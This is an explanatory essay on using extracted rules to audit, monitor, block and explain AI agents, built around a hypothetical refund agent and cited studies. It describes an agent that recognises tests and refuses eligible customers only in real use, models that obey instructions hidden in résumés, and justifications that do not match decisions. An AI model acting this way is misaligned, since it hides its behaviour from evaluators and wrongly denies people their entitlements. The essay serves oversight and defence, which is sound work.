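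*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains why tools that describe a network's internal state with a fixed dictionary of features can become less accurate when the inputs change, for instance to another language. The network's activity shifts in directions that the dictionary covers poorly. Lim, Kim and colleagues partly correct this by rotating the dictionary towards the new directions, which worked at least as well as retraining the tool in their tests. Their method needs examples of the new inputs, so it can't warn an overseer about conditions that nobody has recorded yet.

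*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) identifies the mechanism a model uses to answer familiar questions correctly, then checks whether the model uses the same mechanism on an unfamiliar question. This helps predict whether the new answer will be right. But the overseer has to run the model on the new question first, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting such failures as a significant challenge for interpretability.

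### Model updates and recognised tests

A change to the agent can invalidate a rule as easily as a change in the cases the agent handles. Suppose the supplier updates the model behind the refund agent, and the new version decides differently in 1% of the shop's cases. The rule could then disagree with the agent in 1.5% of cases, up from 0.5%. If the new disagreements all concern one small group, the agent's treatment of that group could change completely.

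The analyst can rerun the recorded requests with the new model to measure fidelity on familiar cases. But the models that Li and colleagues trained were almost equally accurate on familiar strings and still followed different rules on unfamiliar ones. A new version that passes all the old tests may therefore behave differently in situations the tests don't cover. The same risk arises when the shop itself edits the prompt or adds a tool.

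Tests are also less informative if the agent can recognise them. The written reasoning of some language models includes remarks that a situation looks like a test. Suppose the refund agent refuses customers who mention a lawyer, but only when it classifies the request as real. The analyst sends it 10,000 invented requests, some of which mention lawyers, and it approves every eligible one. The two-condition rule then has a fidelity of 100%, and the usual calculation puts the disagreement rate below 0.03%. That limit applies only to invented requests, so sending more of them would make the analyst more confident without revealing the refusals.

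This can happen even when an agent doesn't intend to deceive. The models that judged strings by their first symbol also had a habit that testing on familiar strings would not have revealed.

The simplest check is to compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. If it refuses about fifty eligible customers in 10,000 real requests and none in 10,000 simulated ones, the tests don't represent normal use, whatever the reason. Analysts can also fit their rules to records of real decisions and make test cases by changing a few words in real requests. These methods work worst for the most dangerous actions, because an overseer can't wait for those to happen and has to rely on simulations.

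### A blinded audit with planted flaws

The best way to find out whether an audit detects flaws is to plant some. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, did this in a study from November 2026. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability. From each model they made three flawed copies, which gave 32 models in total, 24 of them flawed. There were three types of flaw:

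- the model underestimated the risk for a subgroup, such as older patients with a certain symptom;
- the effect of a known risk factor was reversed;
- the risk jumped at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could send a model data on invented patients and receive predictions, but could not see how the model worked or whether it was flawed. For each model, it wrote a surrogate formula, a list of problems and a list of surprising relationships. It audited every model three times, and a program judged the results by rules fixed in advance.

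The surrogates reproduced the models closely. Their mean R², the share of the variation in a model's output that the surrogate accounts for, was 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a standard surrogate built by the researchers. But the auditor's formulas had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 in the standard surrogate, so few doctors could understand one at a glance. For two neural networks, Liu and Yang also gave the auditor access to the weights, which raised the mean R² only from 0.947 to 0.951.

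The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on one model, in which a disorder of visual and spatial perception lowered the predicted risk of death instead of raising it. This was the smallest of the reversed effects. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the evidence amounts to 23 of 24 flaws found. A script written to search for the three types of flaw found all 24.

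The auditor also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of these were real features of the models but too small to pass the check, and 15% of the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. When the auditor found a planted flaw, it nearly always listed it first. But it also reported problems in 21 of 24 runs on models without a planted flaw, and in 11 of those runs the program could not find the first problem listed. A reader with only the reports therefore could not have relied on the order of the problems to tell flawed models from clean ones.

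The study shows that the auditor could write a close surrogate and could find flaws. But the surrogate and the list of flaws were separate outputs, so the study doesn't show that someone who read the surrogate would have found the flaws. Even a surrogate with a high R² can miss a flaw. Suppose a flaw shifts a model's output by one unit for 1% of patients, and the output has a variance of 1. A surrogate that misses the flaw but is otherwise perfect would still have an R² of 0.99.

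These models are also much easier to audit than agents. Each takes 25 defined inputs and returns one number, which is always the same for the same patient. The auditor could query thousands of invented patients without side effects. An agent reads free text, samples its replies and takes steps that depend on one another. The planted flaws were also large, and the affected subgroups contained 6% to 13% of patients, while the refund agent's exception affects 0.5% of customers. The auditor's instructions also listed the three types of problem to look for, whereas nobody would have told the auditor of a refund agent to look for an exception involving lawyers.

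### Investigating an incident

After an incident, an investigator has to explain one decision. They need a rule that identifies the factor responsible in that case, so the rule's overall fidelity hardly matters. If a refused customer complains to the shop, the two-condition rule can at best show that something outside the shop's terms influenced the decision.

The best evidence comes from repeating the decision without the suspected factor, here the sentence about the lawyer. The investigator restores the original prompt, memory, tool results and model version, then runs the agent perhaps twenty times with the sentence and twenty times without it. This requires records that many companies may not keep and a model version that the supplier may have withdrawn.

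The safest rule to write down afterwards is a narrow one, such as "in this request, the agent refuses if the customer threatens to call a lawyer". The investigator can extend it to other requests by testing them too. The circuits that failed on variants of the same task suggest that a cause found in one case may not apply to similar ones. If a compiled rule made the decision, the investigator usually needs only a log of the rule and its inputs.

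### Auditing before release

An auditor deciding whether to approve an agent needs to know how often it will break important requirements and which groups will be affected. Extracted rules are most useful here as suggestions for tests. If a rule includes an odd condition, the auditor can test whether the agent itself responds to that condition. A set of rules with no odd conditions is weak evidence that the agent has none, especially if the company seeking approval chose the rules.

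An auditor could test how much an audit detects by following Liu and Yang's design and planting exceptions in copies of the agent, such as an instruction to refuse customers who mention a certain brand. Some copies should have no planted exception, so that the test also measures false alarms. If the auditor plants 24 exceptions and the audit finds them all, it may still miss up to about 12% of similar ones, and probably a larger share of exceptions that are rarer or harder to describe.

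The safest way to present extracted rules to an overseer is to list each one with the conditions under which the auditor tested it and every disagreement found. Approval should rest on tests of the agent, including tests on groups too small to affect the overall score.

### Monitoring

Monitoring can use two kinds of rule. One states what the agent is allowed to do, for example that it may pay only after checking eligibility. Such a rule comes from the shop's written procedure and doesn't need to match the agent's habits, because the overseer is looking for mismatches. The other kind is a surrogate that describes the agent's normal behaviour. A rise in disagreements between the surrogate's predictions and the agent's decisions can show that the agent or its customers have changed.

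Suppose the refund desk handles 1,000 requests a day and the disagreement rate is 0.5%. The overseer should then expect about five disagreements a day. If the rate stays the same and the requests are independent, 15 or more will occur on only about one day in 4,000, so 15 in one day would justify an investigation. But the agent's behavior can change while the number of disagreements stays the same. After an update, it might stop refusing customers who mention a lawyer and start refusing a different group of the same size, so someone should also read a sample of the disagreements.

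The surrogate needs high fidelity on recent cases, and the analyst has to keep measuring that fidelity. An overseer can test the arrangement by inserting a few known violations into the records and counting how many trigger an alert. The safest rule conditions use facts that the software records, such as amounts, dates and the order of tool calls, rather than labels that another language model supplies.

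### Blocking actions

A rule used to block an agent's actions must be correct, whether or not it matches the agent's decisions, and the agent must be unable to bypass it. The evidence should come from comparing the rule with the shop's terms, testing the program or proving it correct, and checking that every payment has to pass through the program.

An instruction in the prompt cannot reliably stop an agent from taking a forbidden action. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested language models that screened job applications. Without special protection, the models obeyed about 65% of requests from staff who had no authority to override a decision, and about 96% of instructions hidden in résumés. When the prompt clearly separated permissions, policy and the applicant's text, the first figure fell to 1% and the second to below 6%. Even at these lower rates, an applicant who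 can try many times may eventually succeed. In the paper's design, the surrounding software still has to enforce permissions for any action that follows.

The safest form is therefore a compiled rule in the payment tool. It should read the amount and the delivery date from the shop's records, because a customer could give false ones in a message. If a guard decides which requests the rule handles, the requests it hands back to the model still have to pass the block before any money goes out.

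A block on payments doesn't help the fifty customers who mention a lawyer, because the agent wrongly refuses to pay them. The shop needs a second rule that stops any refusal of an eligible customer and sends it to a person. This rule uses only the amount and the date, so it catches all fifty refusals even if nobody at the shop discovers why the agent refused.

### Giving reasons to an affected person

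A person who asks why an agent refused them needs to know which factors decided their case, in terms they can understand and dispute. An extracted rule is often worst at explaining these cases. The shop's rule does not account for a third of the refusals, and those fifty customers have the most reason to complain.

An overseer cannot safely rely on the agent's own explanation instead. Roy and colleagues found that the language models' decisions often did not match the justifications they gave, and that an attempted manipulation could cause a mismatch even when the decision stayed the same. Their test checked only whether the reasons fitted the decision, the résumé and the permissions in force, so a justification could pass and still leave out the real reason.

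Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives some people a right to an explanation from the organisation that made a decision affecting them. The organisation must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful", but the article sets no measure of fidelity. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in employment, education and access to essential services. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected job applicant might qualify, but a customer with a claim for two broken cups almost certainly would not.

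It is less clear when people can start using this right. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 but changed neither the general date nor Article 86, so on paper the right to an explanation already applies. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A company could argue that no Annex III system legally counts as high-risk until those rules apply.

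The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that were already on the market before the postponed date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Read literally, the exemption could exclude many systems now in use from Article 86. Rejected applicants can't yet be sure of getting an explanation, though a cautious employer would prepare now to give one.

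The EU's older data protection law, the GDPR, also applies. According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that are fully automated, while Article 86 also covers those in which a person takes part. An employer therefore can't avoid Article 86 by having someone sign off on the model's recommendation.

The safest way to give reasons is to let a readable rule make the decision, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes cases. An employer, for example, can then tell an applicant that the job requires a nursing licence and that the application doesn't list one. If a language model read the application, the employer should mention that too, because the applicant may have listed the licence on a page that the model misread.
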